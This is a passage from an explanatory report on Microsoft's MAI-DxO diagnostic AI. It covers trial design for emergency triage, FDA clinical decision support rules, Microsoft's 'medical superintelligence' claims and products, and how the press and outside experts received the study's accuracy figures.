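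Keeping the physicians' evaluations independent is an improvement on AMIE's clinic study, in which doctors received the AI's transcript before they saw the patient. But MAI-DxO could agree with a doctor and still be wrong. If it ranks a patient as urgent and the doctor doesn't, only later events, such as emergency surgery, a transfer to intensive care, or a return visit two days later, can show which judgment was correct. The study will need to follow patients for at least that long.

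The safeguards also need more thought than they did for AMIE, whose patients had non-emergency complaints. Someone in an emergency waiting room can deteriorate while typing. MAI-DxO may also flag a possible heart attack in a patient whom the nurse has ranked as low priority. Telling the nurse would spoil the comparison for that patient, but if the researchers say nothing, the patient could die. The researchers should decide beforehand which findings staff must hear about immediately, and analyse the patients with those findings separately.

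Even a good result would apply to only some emergency patients. The sickest often arrive by ambulance and never sit in the waiting room, and others are in too much pain to answer a long list of questions.

The researchers should also check whether the system treats different groups of patients equally, because an average accuracy score could easily hide unequal treatment. A team at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas used records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess to test AI models on pairs of patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one later got worse. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that adding one stigmatising detail to the record moved some high-risk patients down the queue.

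Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that Adam Rodman, who directs an AI programme at Beth Israel Deaconess, sees emergency triage as one of the places where reasoning models could be especially useful. But after his own team's study of o1, he stressed that good scores on past records are not the same as safe bedside care and called for carefully controlled trials on new patients, according to Hoodline's *Boston's New AI Hotshot Out-Triages ER Docs, Study Finds* (2026).

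### Which study would answer which question?

The safest way to start is a silent comparison, in which the system assesses each patient but staff provide care as usual without seeing its answer. The Mount Sinai study compared nurses and software in roughly this way, and covered nearly 47,000 visits in about two months. A silent comparison can measure accuracy on real patients, including the rate of false alarms, but it can't show what staff would do with the advice.

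The Boston plan sounds similar, but it may not be completely silent, because patients talk to MAI-DxO themselves. A patient who has just answered 15 careful questions may give the nurse a clearer account a few minutes later. The physicians could then do better than usual, which would make MAI-DxO's advantage look smaller.

In supervised use, staff see the system's advice and make the decision. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of an AI tool for triage nurses. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. This kind of study shows how staff respond to the advice, including whether they follow it when it is wrong. But unless the tool is assigned at random, something else, such as extra staff or a quiet month,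 could explain part of any improvement.

A randomised trial deals with that problem by assigning patients at random to care with MAI-DxO or ordinary care, so the two groups should be alike in every other respect. What the trial measures also matters. The hospital's *Better Together* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which physicians who used AI performed better, but it measured the physicians' performance rather than their patients' recovery. For MAI-DxO, the most useful measures would be deaths, emergency returns and serious complications.

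Such a trial has to be large because bad outcomes are fairly rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. To detect a difference in diagnostic accuracy as large as the one on the emergency cases, 47% against 80%, about 30 patients per group would be enough. Now suppose that 5% of patients come to serious harm with ordinary care and 4% do with MAI-DxO. That would be a very worthwhile improvement, but detecting it would take about 6,700 patients per group.

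In a triage trial, moving one patient up the queue moves others down, so patients in the ordinary group could be worse off because of the trial itself. Researchers can avoid most of this by randomising whole days instead of individuals. But patients who arrive on the same day share the same staff and crowding, so each one adds less new information. With 100 patients a day and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial would need about twice as many patients as one that randomised individuals (1 + 99 × 0.01), or 27,000 in total, which would take about nine months. The Beth Israel Deaconess department averaged nearly 130 visits a day between 2011 and 2019, so this is feasible there, but only if most patients take part.

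### What would US device rules require?

The rules depend on what the software does and who uses it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Software must meet all four legal criteria to be excluded. The current version of the FDA's guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 6 January 2026. The law firm summary *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision was not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

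The table applies the criteria, in simplified form, to MAI-DxO. The assessments are a reading of the published rules, not an FDA decision.

| The software must | MAI-DxO as tested on SDBench | MAI-DxO in a waiting room |
|---|---|---|
| Not process medical images or signals | Meets this, since findings arrive as text | Fails if it reads heart tracings or scans |
| Display or analyse medical information | Meets this | Probably meets this |
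| Support a health professional's decisions without dictating them | Unclear, since it commits to one disease | Doubtful, since patients use it directly and triage is urgent |
| Let the professional check the basis of its advice | Partly, through the panel's printed remarks | Harder, since a busy nurse has little time to check |

Teaching the system to read X-rays and heart tracings would remove one of the benchmark's main limitations, but because of the first criterion, it would also bring the system under the device rules.

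The FDA's 2022 guidance clearly classed software that gives a single answer as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The 2026 revision drops that wording, and the FDA says it won't enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements. That might cover some of MAI-DxO's diagnoses, but probably not one it has picked from three plausible candidates. Showing the clinician all three, with the evidence for each, would make enforcement less likely.

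Triage is harder to fit into the exemption. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, another law firm's summary, tells developers to expect device oversight if their software issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic. The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so a version that told patients how urgent their condition was would not qualify. MAI-DxO would therefore probably count as a device if Microsoft sold it for use in waiting rooms. Microsoft would then normally need FDA authorisation before selling it, although a research study can go ahead under separate rules for experimental devices.

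The agency has not yet decided what evidence it would want from a generative AI device. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in its article *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A version of MAI-DxO that suggested to a nurse how to order the queue would act less independently than one that reordered the queue itself. But if the nurse usually followed the suggestion, a missed heart attack could do just as much harm.

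## What does Microsoft mean by "medical superintelligence", and what is it building?

Microsoft defines "medical superintelligence" as AI that would surpass today's strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and in coordinating care at every stage. Microsoft published this definition alongside the *Science* study, Сизов reports. Besides diagnosing illness, the AI would help choose a treatment, adjust it as the illness changes, and consider what the patient wants and what care is available, according to 字母榜.

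Microsoft has so far built a system that beats individual generalists at naming diseases in simulated cases. It is also developing a medical model with the Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit American hospital group, and has other health products in use. It hasn't said that the model or any of these products runs on MAI-DxO.

### The phrase came before the definition

The phrase "medical superintelligence" appears in the title of King and Nori's June 2025 post but not in its text. They made the narrower claim that in many aspects of clinical reasoning, AI can exceed any individual physician because it combines breadth with depth. They called MAI-DxO a research demonstration. They also said that AI would complement doctors, whose work includes handling ambiguity and building trust in ways that AI "isn't set up to do".

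Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, described the result in stronger terms. GeekWire quotes his LinkedIn post calling it "a big step towards medical superintelligence", and Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* quotes him calling it "a genuine step". He and King had worked on this kind of project before at DeepMind, the AI company that Suleyman co-founded and Google bought in 2014. DeepMind then bought King's start-up, which made an app for managing clinical tasks, and the two men launched DeepMind Health together.

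In November 2025 Microsoft formed the MAI Superintelligence Team under Suleyman, to work first on medical diagnosis. Tech Economy's *Microsoft Sets Up ‘MAI Superintelligence Team’ to Develop AI for Medical Diagnostics* describes MAI-DxO as central to the team's direction and the aim as AI that outperforms people in specific domains. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, so this aim is more modest.

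Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft had a "line of sight to medical superintelligence in the next two to three years", but that it would still require breakthroughs (Dastin, *Microsoft's Superintelligence Team to Target Medical Diagnosis*). The forecast is hard to check because it could mean that Microsoft will have a finished system by late 2028 or only that it will know by then how to build one.

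Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) came out on the same day as the *Science* study. By then, according to Сизов, Suleyman was predicting that health models would become an order of magnitude more capable within 24 to 36 months. Suleyman didn't specify a measure. He could have meant a tenfold drop in errors, from 51 of the 304 NEJM cases to about five, since accuracy can't rise tenfold from 83%.

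SDBench probably couldn't detect that improvement. The preprint's Judge seems to have marked some correct answers wrong, and at that rate even a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on about 11 of the 304 cases.

### The goal and the test

Microsoft's definition sets a much higher bar than the study did.

| Microsoft's goal | What the study tested |
|---|---|
| Surpass the strongest human-led health systems | A comparison with generalists who each worked alone |
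| Coordinate care | One player, with no colleagues and no way to refer the patient |
| Choose a treatment and adjust it later | Nothing after the player names a disease |
| Consider the patient's wishes and the care available | Estimated costs, with any test available on request |

SDBench couldn't have shown that MAI-DxO beats a health system, even if Microsoft had recruited one to take part, because the benchmark's correct answers are the diagnoses that hospitals reached. The doctors who treated the NEJM patients score 100% by definition, so MAI-DxO can at best match them.

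(Hospitals don't really solve every case. The journal mostly prints the ones that somebody solved.)

A better test would use patients who were correctly diagnosed only months later, perhaps at another hospital. Researchers could give the system the records from the first visit and see whether it finds the disease sooner than the doctors did. This test would allow the system to do better than the health system did, and patients might benefit from an earlier diagnosis. The researchers would also have to include patients whose first diagnosis was right, or a system that always disagreed with the hospital would do well.

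### Is it a step?

Microsoft has a reasonable case that MAI-DxO is a step towards medical superintelligence. The system chooses questions and tests, which is closer to a doctor's work than answering exam questions, and the researchers measured spending as well as accuracy. It also has the breadth that King and Nori emphasise, even if it falls short of a specialist in each field.

King's other argument, made to TechCrunch and reported by Сизов, is that the biggest problem in healthcare is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply. Begeek sees this shortage as the real selling point and calls the superintelligence label very ambitious. The shortage is a good reason to build diagnostic software, but not to call it superintelligence. A clinic without a cardiologist would gain a lot from software that matched an average cardiologist, even if it didn't outperform the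 best hospital in the country.

It is also unclear whether this step was Microsoft's, because most of the lead over physicians came from GPT-5, which OpenAI built. Microsoft contributed the benchmark, the five roles and the savings on tests. These are useful, but the reliance on OpenAI's model makes the result weaker evidence that Microsoft itself is close to building a superior medical intelligence.

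Suleyman expects progress to speed up once people are using a company's model, because the company can then find and fix its mistakes. He says this happened first with chatbots and then with coding, and he expects it to start next year with medical records and support for clinical decisions.

The comparison with coding is probably too optimistic. A programmer can often find out within seconds whether code works, but a missed cancer may not show up for a year, and then at a different hospital. Sometimes no test ever confirms the diagnosis, as with more than half of the patients in AMIE's clinic study. Microsoft could still learn quickly from mistakes that doctors notice and correct immediately, but these tend to be less dangerous.

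### The Mayo Clinic model

Microsoft and Mayo announced their model in early June 2026. The companies told Olsen (2026, *Mayo's latest AI bet*) that it should support earlier and more accurate diagnoses and treatment planning. Suleyman told TechCrunch that its release was planned for 2027.

The model differs from MAI-DxO, which gives instructions to models other companies have trained. According to Mayo Clinic, the partners are building a model specifically for healthcare, using Mayo's medical expertise and its clinical data with patients' identities removed. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its hospitals, where staff can test and refine it. Microsoft plans to offer it to other organisations through Azure, its cloud computing business.

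Mayo also contributes "longitudinal insights" (the announcement's term), meaning knowledge of how patients fare over time. This matters for treatment and follow-up, which are part of Microsoft's definition but aren't covered by SDBench. Suleyman hopes that by 2027 AI will be able to forecast quite precisely how a patient's medical record might develop.

Such forecasts could be very useful, because a warning that a patient's kidneys are likely to fail within a year gives the doctor time to act. But predicting what will happen to a patient is different from knowing which treatment would help. In a hypothetical example, doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients.

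| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Milder illness | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All patients | 245 of 900 (27%) | 170 of 1,100 (15%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet patients who take it die almost twice as often overall. A model given only the drug and the outcome would correctly predict more deaths among people on the drug, but a doctor who stopped prescribing it for that reason would harm patients. The model can correct for this if the records show how ill each patient was. However, doctors also respond to things they never write down, such as how frail someone looks. The partners would need trials as well as accurate forecasts to show that the model chooses treatments better than Mayo's doctors.

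Testing at Mayo first is sensible because the people who know the data best can look for mistakes. But it could also make the model look more accurate than it would be elsewhere, since its training data will reflect Mayo's patients and record-keeping. Results from a hospital that contributed no data would be more convincing.

*Our values in operation*, a page from Microsoft AI's Health Superintelligence team, describes the Mayo partnership as building on the work on MAI-DxO. That could just mean that the team learned from the earlier project. Microsoft could also run the finished Mayo model inside MAI-DxO, which can work with any capable model, but it hasn't said that it will. If the model is very strong, MAI-DxO's five roles might not add much, just as they added little to GPT-5.5 on the emergency cases.

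### Copilot Health and Dragon Copilot

In March 2026, Microsoft launched Copilot Health, a separate health version of its Copilot assistant intended for the public. It combines a person's medical records, wearable device readings and laboratory results, explains them and suggests what to do, according to Breen (2026) in *Microsoft Launches AI Health Copilot*. Breen also reports that Microsoft presented it as progress towards medical superintelligence. Microsoft has since opened a preview to US subscribers of Microsoft 365 Personal, Family and Premium.

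In June 2025 King and Nori counted more than 50 million health-related sessions a day across Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and Copilot. Microsoft AI now expects the Mayo model to improve Copilot Health, but doesn't say whether Copilot Health uses MAI-DxO.

Even if it did, the 83% score wouldn't carry over. In the study, MAI-DxO could order tests, while someone at home with a phone can mostly just answer questions. Many users will also be healthy, so false alarms would matter more.

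Microsoft AI says that hundreds of clinicians and outside reviewers inform the product's development, and that its processes meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Certification is a good sign about the company's procedures, but it doesn't measure how often the medical advice is right.

Dragon Copilot mostly handles paperwork for clinicians. It organises appointment notes and drafts referral letters and take-home summaries for patients. According to 字母榜, Microsoft said in March 2026 that more than 100,000 clinicians used it in their daily work. Healthcare Dive's *A more connected approach for AI in healthcare* (2026), a sponsored article, repeats the figure and credits the product with improving outcomes. The number of users can't establish that outcomes improved, but it does show that Microsoft already has a way to get new software to many clinicians.

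Bruce (2026), in *Microsoft tests Dragon Copilot nursing AI beyond med-surg units*, reports that Microsoft is trying the nursing version of Dragon Copilot outside general medical and surgical wards and adding a mode in which nurses practise on AI patients.

Dragon Copilot didn't originally depend on MAI-DxO. King and Nori listed Dragon Copilot as an existing product in the same post where they called MAI-DxO a research demonstration. According to Сизов, Microsoft now sees MAI-DxO as an extension of the dictation and radiology tools it sells. A future version of Dragon Copilot might therefore suggest a diagnosis as well as write up the appointment. Suleyman wants Microsoft to have leading products for clinical decision support within the next few years.

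| | Who it is for | Stage in late 2026 | Does it use MAI-DxO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic model | Mayo's staff first, then other organisations | In development | Separate model; Microsoft hasn't said whether it will combine the two |
| Copilot Health | The public | US preview | Microsoft hasn't said |
| Dragon Copilot | Doctors and nurses | In use | Not when MAI-DxO first appeared; Microsoft hasn't announced a change |

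Of Microsoft's announced plans, only the study at Beth Israel Deaconess clearly involves putting MAI-DxO itself in front of patients.

### One division for research and products

Microsoft announced a reorganisation along with the October results. It is moving health scientists from Microsoft Research into Microsoft AI, as well as the teams behind Dragon Copilot and PowerScribe, a reporting tool for radiologists. 박 reports that Microsoft aims to speed up development by bringing scattered health teams together.

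This could help the research, because people who already work with hospitals know what a doctor has time to read between patients, and the SDBench researchers know how to test a diagnosis. But it also puts the people who measure the AI's performance in the same division as the people who need to sell it.

The study already had that problem, because its authors include Microsoft executives and all 15 own shares in the company. Lapid identifies Nori, the preprint's lead author, as head of AI at Microsoft AI Health, and says that King's team is developing the technology. These ties give Microsoft a reason to choose flattering comparisons and an impressive name, though they don't make the scores wrong, and *Science* did review the paper. A test by a hospital with no stake in the product would therefore be stronger evidence.

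Breen lists health products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon that compete with Microsoft's. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect ChatGPT for Healthcare to patient records in Epic, a widely used record system, 字母榜 reports. OpenAI also supplied the model behind MAI-DxO's headline score, so Microsoft has relied on a competitor. This may be one reason Microsoft wants a medical model that doesn't come from OpenAI, although under the Mayo agreement Microsoft won't own that model either.

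## How did the press and outside experts respond?

Most news reports in October and November 2026 repeated Microsoft's accuracy figures correctly, but their headlines compared MAI-DxO with different groups of doctors, and many left out important limits. Reuters and TechCrunch, whose stories other outlets reprinted or drew on, quoted only people from Microsoft. Much of the sharpest outside criticism came in the summer of 2025, when doctors responded to the preprint, and the *Science* version addressed some of it.

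### Reuters, Fox Business and TechCrunch

Reuters reported on 22 October that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. These physicians could use textbooks and the internet, as Lapid noted, which makes this the fairer of the two available comparisons. But Lapid did not make clear that no patients took part. Lapid described a tool that "diagnoses patients step by step" and used the word "simulated" only for the panel of experts inside the software.

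Lapid also reported that investigations cost less when the orchestrator designs them than when doctors do, but that is true only of the versions with a spending limit.

A day later, Fox Business published *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026), which used the same multiple in its summary. The headline specifies "generalist" doctors, but the page title shown in browser tabs omits that word and says the tool diagnoses complex cases "twice as well as doctors". That wording includes specialists such as cardiologists, whom the study didn't test.

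TechCrunch was more careful, judging by Сизов's Ukrainian report, which follows its coverage. Сизов mentions the simulation in the first sentence and the missing specialists in the third paragraph. Сизов also examines how much of the result came from the underlying models, and adds that the five roles barely changed GPT-5's accuracy or costs on the emergency cases. So plain GPT-5 probably scored close to MAI-DxO's 80% on those cases.

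A Microsoft spokesperson told TechCrunch that orchestration helps with the broader problem of improving accuracy while lowering cost. This is a good answer for the NEJM cases but not for the emergency cases.

In the interviews, Microsoft's Dominic King gave some new details about the planned study in Boston. He told TechCrunch that patients will receive standard care and that those who consent will use MAI-DxO in parallel. He expects it to be the largest study of its kind. King told The Verge that it could begin within the next couple of months, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), a report on the Indian news site Ummid.

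### Four times, twice or 1.7 times?

Three multiples circulated in October, all from the same study. The last column shows the highest multiple a perfect system could have reached against the same doctors.

| Multiple in the coverage | Doctors in the comparison | Calculation | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to four times" | Closed-book, NEJM cases | 83.2 / 22.3 ≈ 3.7 | 4.5 |
| "More than twice" | Open-book, NEJM cases | 83.2 / 36.1 ≈ 2.3 | 2.8 |
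| "1.7 times" | Emergency cases | 80.3 / 46.8 ≈ 1.7 | 2.1 |

"Up to four times" is the weakest choice, because it rounds 3.7 up and relies on the score of doctors who couldn't look anything up. Ummid used it in a headline, although the same article quotes the abstract of the *Science* paper, which uses the open-book score of 36.1%. The headline's wording, "4 times more accurate", is slightly worse still, because it literally means five times the doctors' score, or about 112%.

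박 gives all three multiples and explains them correctly in the body of the article, but the Korean subheading applies 3.7 to both rare diseases and emergencies. The correct figure for emergencies is 1.7, so someone who read only the top of the page would think the advantage there was more than twice as large as it is.

The abstract pairs the emergency physicians' 46.8% with the open-book score from the NEJM cases, which suggests that the emergency physicians could also use reference materials. If so, the 2.3 and 1.7 figures compare MAI-DxO with doctors who had similar resources.

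Even then, the drop from 2.3 to 1.7 is partly because accuracy ratios have a ceiling. When doctors already get 47% right, no system can be three times as accurate. Comparing errors avoids this ceiling. Open-book physicians made 3.8 times as many errors as MAI-DxO on the NEJM cases (63.9 / 16.8), and physicians made 2.7 times as many on the emergency cases (53.2 / 19.7). By this measure, MAI-DxO's advantage is still smaller on the emergency cases but looks larger than "1.7 times" suggests.

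The headlines also credit the orchestrator with an advantage that came mostly from the underlying models. On the NEJM cases, plain GPT-5 scored 2.2 times as high as the open-book physicians, so "more than twice as accurate as doctors" was already true of OpenAI's model alone. On the emergency cases, plain GPT-5.5 scored about 1.8 times as high as the physicians, slightly more than the multiple Microsoft advertised for MAI-DxO.

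### Which limits reached readers?

The table compares five of the October reports.

| | Said the cases were simulated? | Said specialists or teams were missing? | What it said about cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapid (Reuters) | No | No | Lower than doctors' costs, with no version named |
| Сизов (following TechCrunch) | Yes | Yes | Lower than plain GPT-5's costs; no figure for doctors |
| 박 | No | Yes | A half or a third of existing systems' costs, with no version named |
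| *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* | Only as "controlled tests" | No | "Lower-cost diagnoses", with no version named |
| EconoTimes | Yes | Yes | Less than half of comparison systems' costs, for a version with 81% accuracy |

None of the five told readers that the most accurate version spent more than the doctors did. EconoTimes came closest. It tied the saving to the 81% version and warned that the estimates don't represent savings in a hospital. Antipov's report for SecurityLab was an exception because it rejected the idea that the AI always finds the cheaper route.

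By contrast, 박 makes the strongest claim for the simulation, calling the NEJM experiment a "clinical validation" of the tool. That term normally suggests an evaluation with patients.

A Fox News consumer technology column on 1 November handled this point better than the Reuters story. It gave the 83% and 36% scores and described the result as more than twice the accuracy "under the study's testing conditions". It then warned, in two sentences, of "an important catch": the test was a simulation and did not have specialists working together.

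IBTimes UK wrote in its headline that Microsoft claims its system is better at diagnosing "than real doctors", and explained in the subheading that the researchers used simulations instead of real consultations. Anyone who sees only the headline on social media misses this main limit. EconoTimes avoided the problem by giving the score, 83%, in its headline and calling the test a benchmark there.

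### What did outside experts say?

On the day of publication, Yusuf Yesil, a physician and clinical biochemist, called the result a measurable step forward "on paper" and saw it as a sign of a growing gap between generalists and algorithms on rare or convoluted cases. Yesil's main criticism was that simulated files lack the noise and missing data found in a hospital. Yesil founded a health AI company but mentions no connection with Microsoft in the commentary.

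The point about noise is strong, because the Gatekeeper's invented results are so tidy. Other parts of the commentary are less accurate. Yesil calls the cases "static", but a player on SDBench has to request nearly every finding. Yesil also writes that real-world trials are under way at both the Mayo Clinic and Beth Israel Deaconess, but Microsoft's announced project with Mayo is to develop a separate model.

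Yesil concludes that such tools remain "sophisticated lookup engines" until trial data arrives. This seems too dismissive. The open-book physicians, who had textbooks and the internet, got 36% right. Looking something up requires an idea of what to look for, and coming up with that idea is a large part of what the benchmark tests.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment published in *Nature Medicine* earlier in 2026, offers a more favourable view of the field, though it isn't a response to the *Science* paper. Its supplement cites randomised trials and physician-graded evaluations in which leading models matched or outperformed clinicians on selected tasks. These findings make Microsoft's result look less like an outlier, though most of the studies also used simulated cases.

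Two well-known commentators on medical AI, the cardiologist Eric Topol and Adam Rodman, of the Harvard o1 study, have ties to the project. The researchers thanked both men in the 2025 preprint for sharing their insights, and Rodman works at the hospital where Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO. The thanks don't mean that either man endorses the results, but readers should know about these ties if either praises or defends the study.

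The anonymous reviewers at *Science* were also outside experts, and probably the ones who examined the work most closely. Their approval means they found the methods and conclusions sound enough to publish, but it doesn't show whether hospitals should use the system.

### The reception in 2025

The first headlines were bolder. *Time*'s headline for Park (2025), *Microsoft’s AI Is Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Disease*, did not mention rare cases, generalists or a simulation. In *Fortune*, Mikhail (2025), *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, reported that the AI was four times as accurate as doctors. That was a fair description of the preprint's numbers, since 85.5 / 19.9 is about 4.3 and the only doctors in the study worked closed-book. In October 2026 journalists had a better comparison, so they had less reason to repeat the earlier one.

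Mikhail reported the limits on the doctors and the choice of cases. But the article wrongly says that Microsoft trained MAI-DxO with the standard Medical Licensing Examination, which makes it sound like a medical model. GeekWire wrote that the tool outperformed "a panel of medical doctors", but the 21 doctors worked separately, and the only panel was the simulated one.

*Medical Economics*, a trade magazine for physicians, was more sceptical. Shryock (2025), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms physicians on complex diagnostic challenges*, joked that the company behind Clippy and Windows Vista now considered its AI smarter than doctors, or at least than doctors "with limited resources". The comparison with doctors whose resources were limited is the preprint's most obvious weakness.

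Dominic Ng, a doctor who writes a neuroscience newsletter, made the fullest case against the preprint in a series of social media posts, which the blog New Savanna (2025) collected. Ng credited Microsoft with two key innovations, the benchmark and the orchestrator. But Ng wrote that about 95% of sore throats are viral and the study included no healthy patients, so nobody knew whether the AI would order a biopsy for every patient with a sore throat to rule out rhabdomyosarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer.

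Ng also called the comparison with physicians "rigged" because the doctors couldn't search for symptoms, use medical databases or call a specialist. The word is unfair, since the researchers disclosed these restrictions and gave a reason for them, but the later open-book scores suggest that the restrictions did matter.

Ng's last objection was that the researchers never tested the decision to stop investigating. This is partly right, because doctors and AI systems on SDBench choose when to stop but can finish only by naming a disease. A system that stops at the right point when a patient has a rare cancer could therefore still fail to recognize that a worried patient is healthy and can go home.

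The *Science* version answered some of the 2025 criticisms more fully than others.

| Criticism of the preprint | Change in the *Science* version | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors couldn't look things up | Added an open-book group | Apparently no AI tools for the doctors |
| Doctors couldn't consult anyone | None | Still generalists working alone |
| Every case was rare or difficult | Added 325 emergency cases | Those patients were probably all ill enough for admission |
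| No test of when to reassure a patient | None reported | False alarms are still unmeasured |
| Outsiders couldn't run the benchmark | Released its code | Restricted cases, and no code for the orchestrator |

The released code would let outsiders try Ng's sore throat test. A researcher could invent 100 cases in the same format as the practice cases, make 95 of them viral infections, and count how many biopsies a model orders. The scoring guide would need a way to mark "no further tests" as correct. Even testing GPT-5 on its own would show whether it orders unnecessary tests for an ordinary sore throat.
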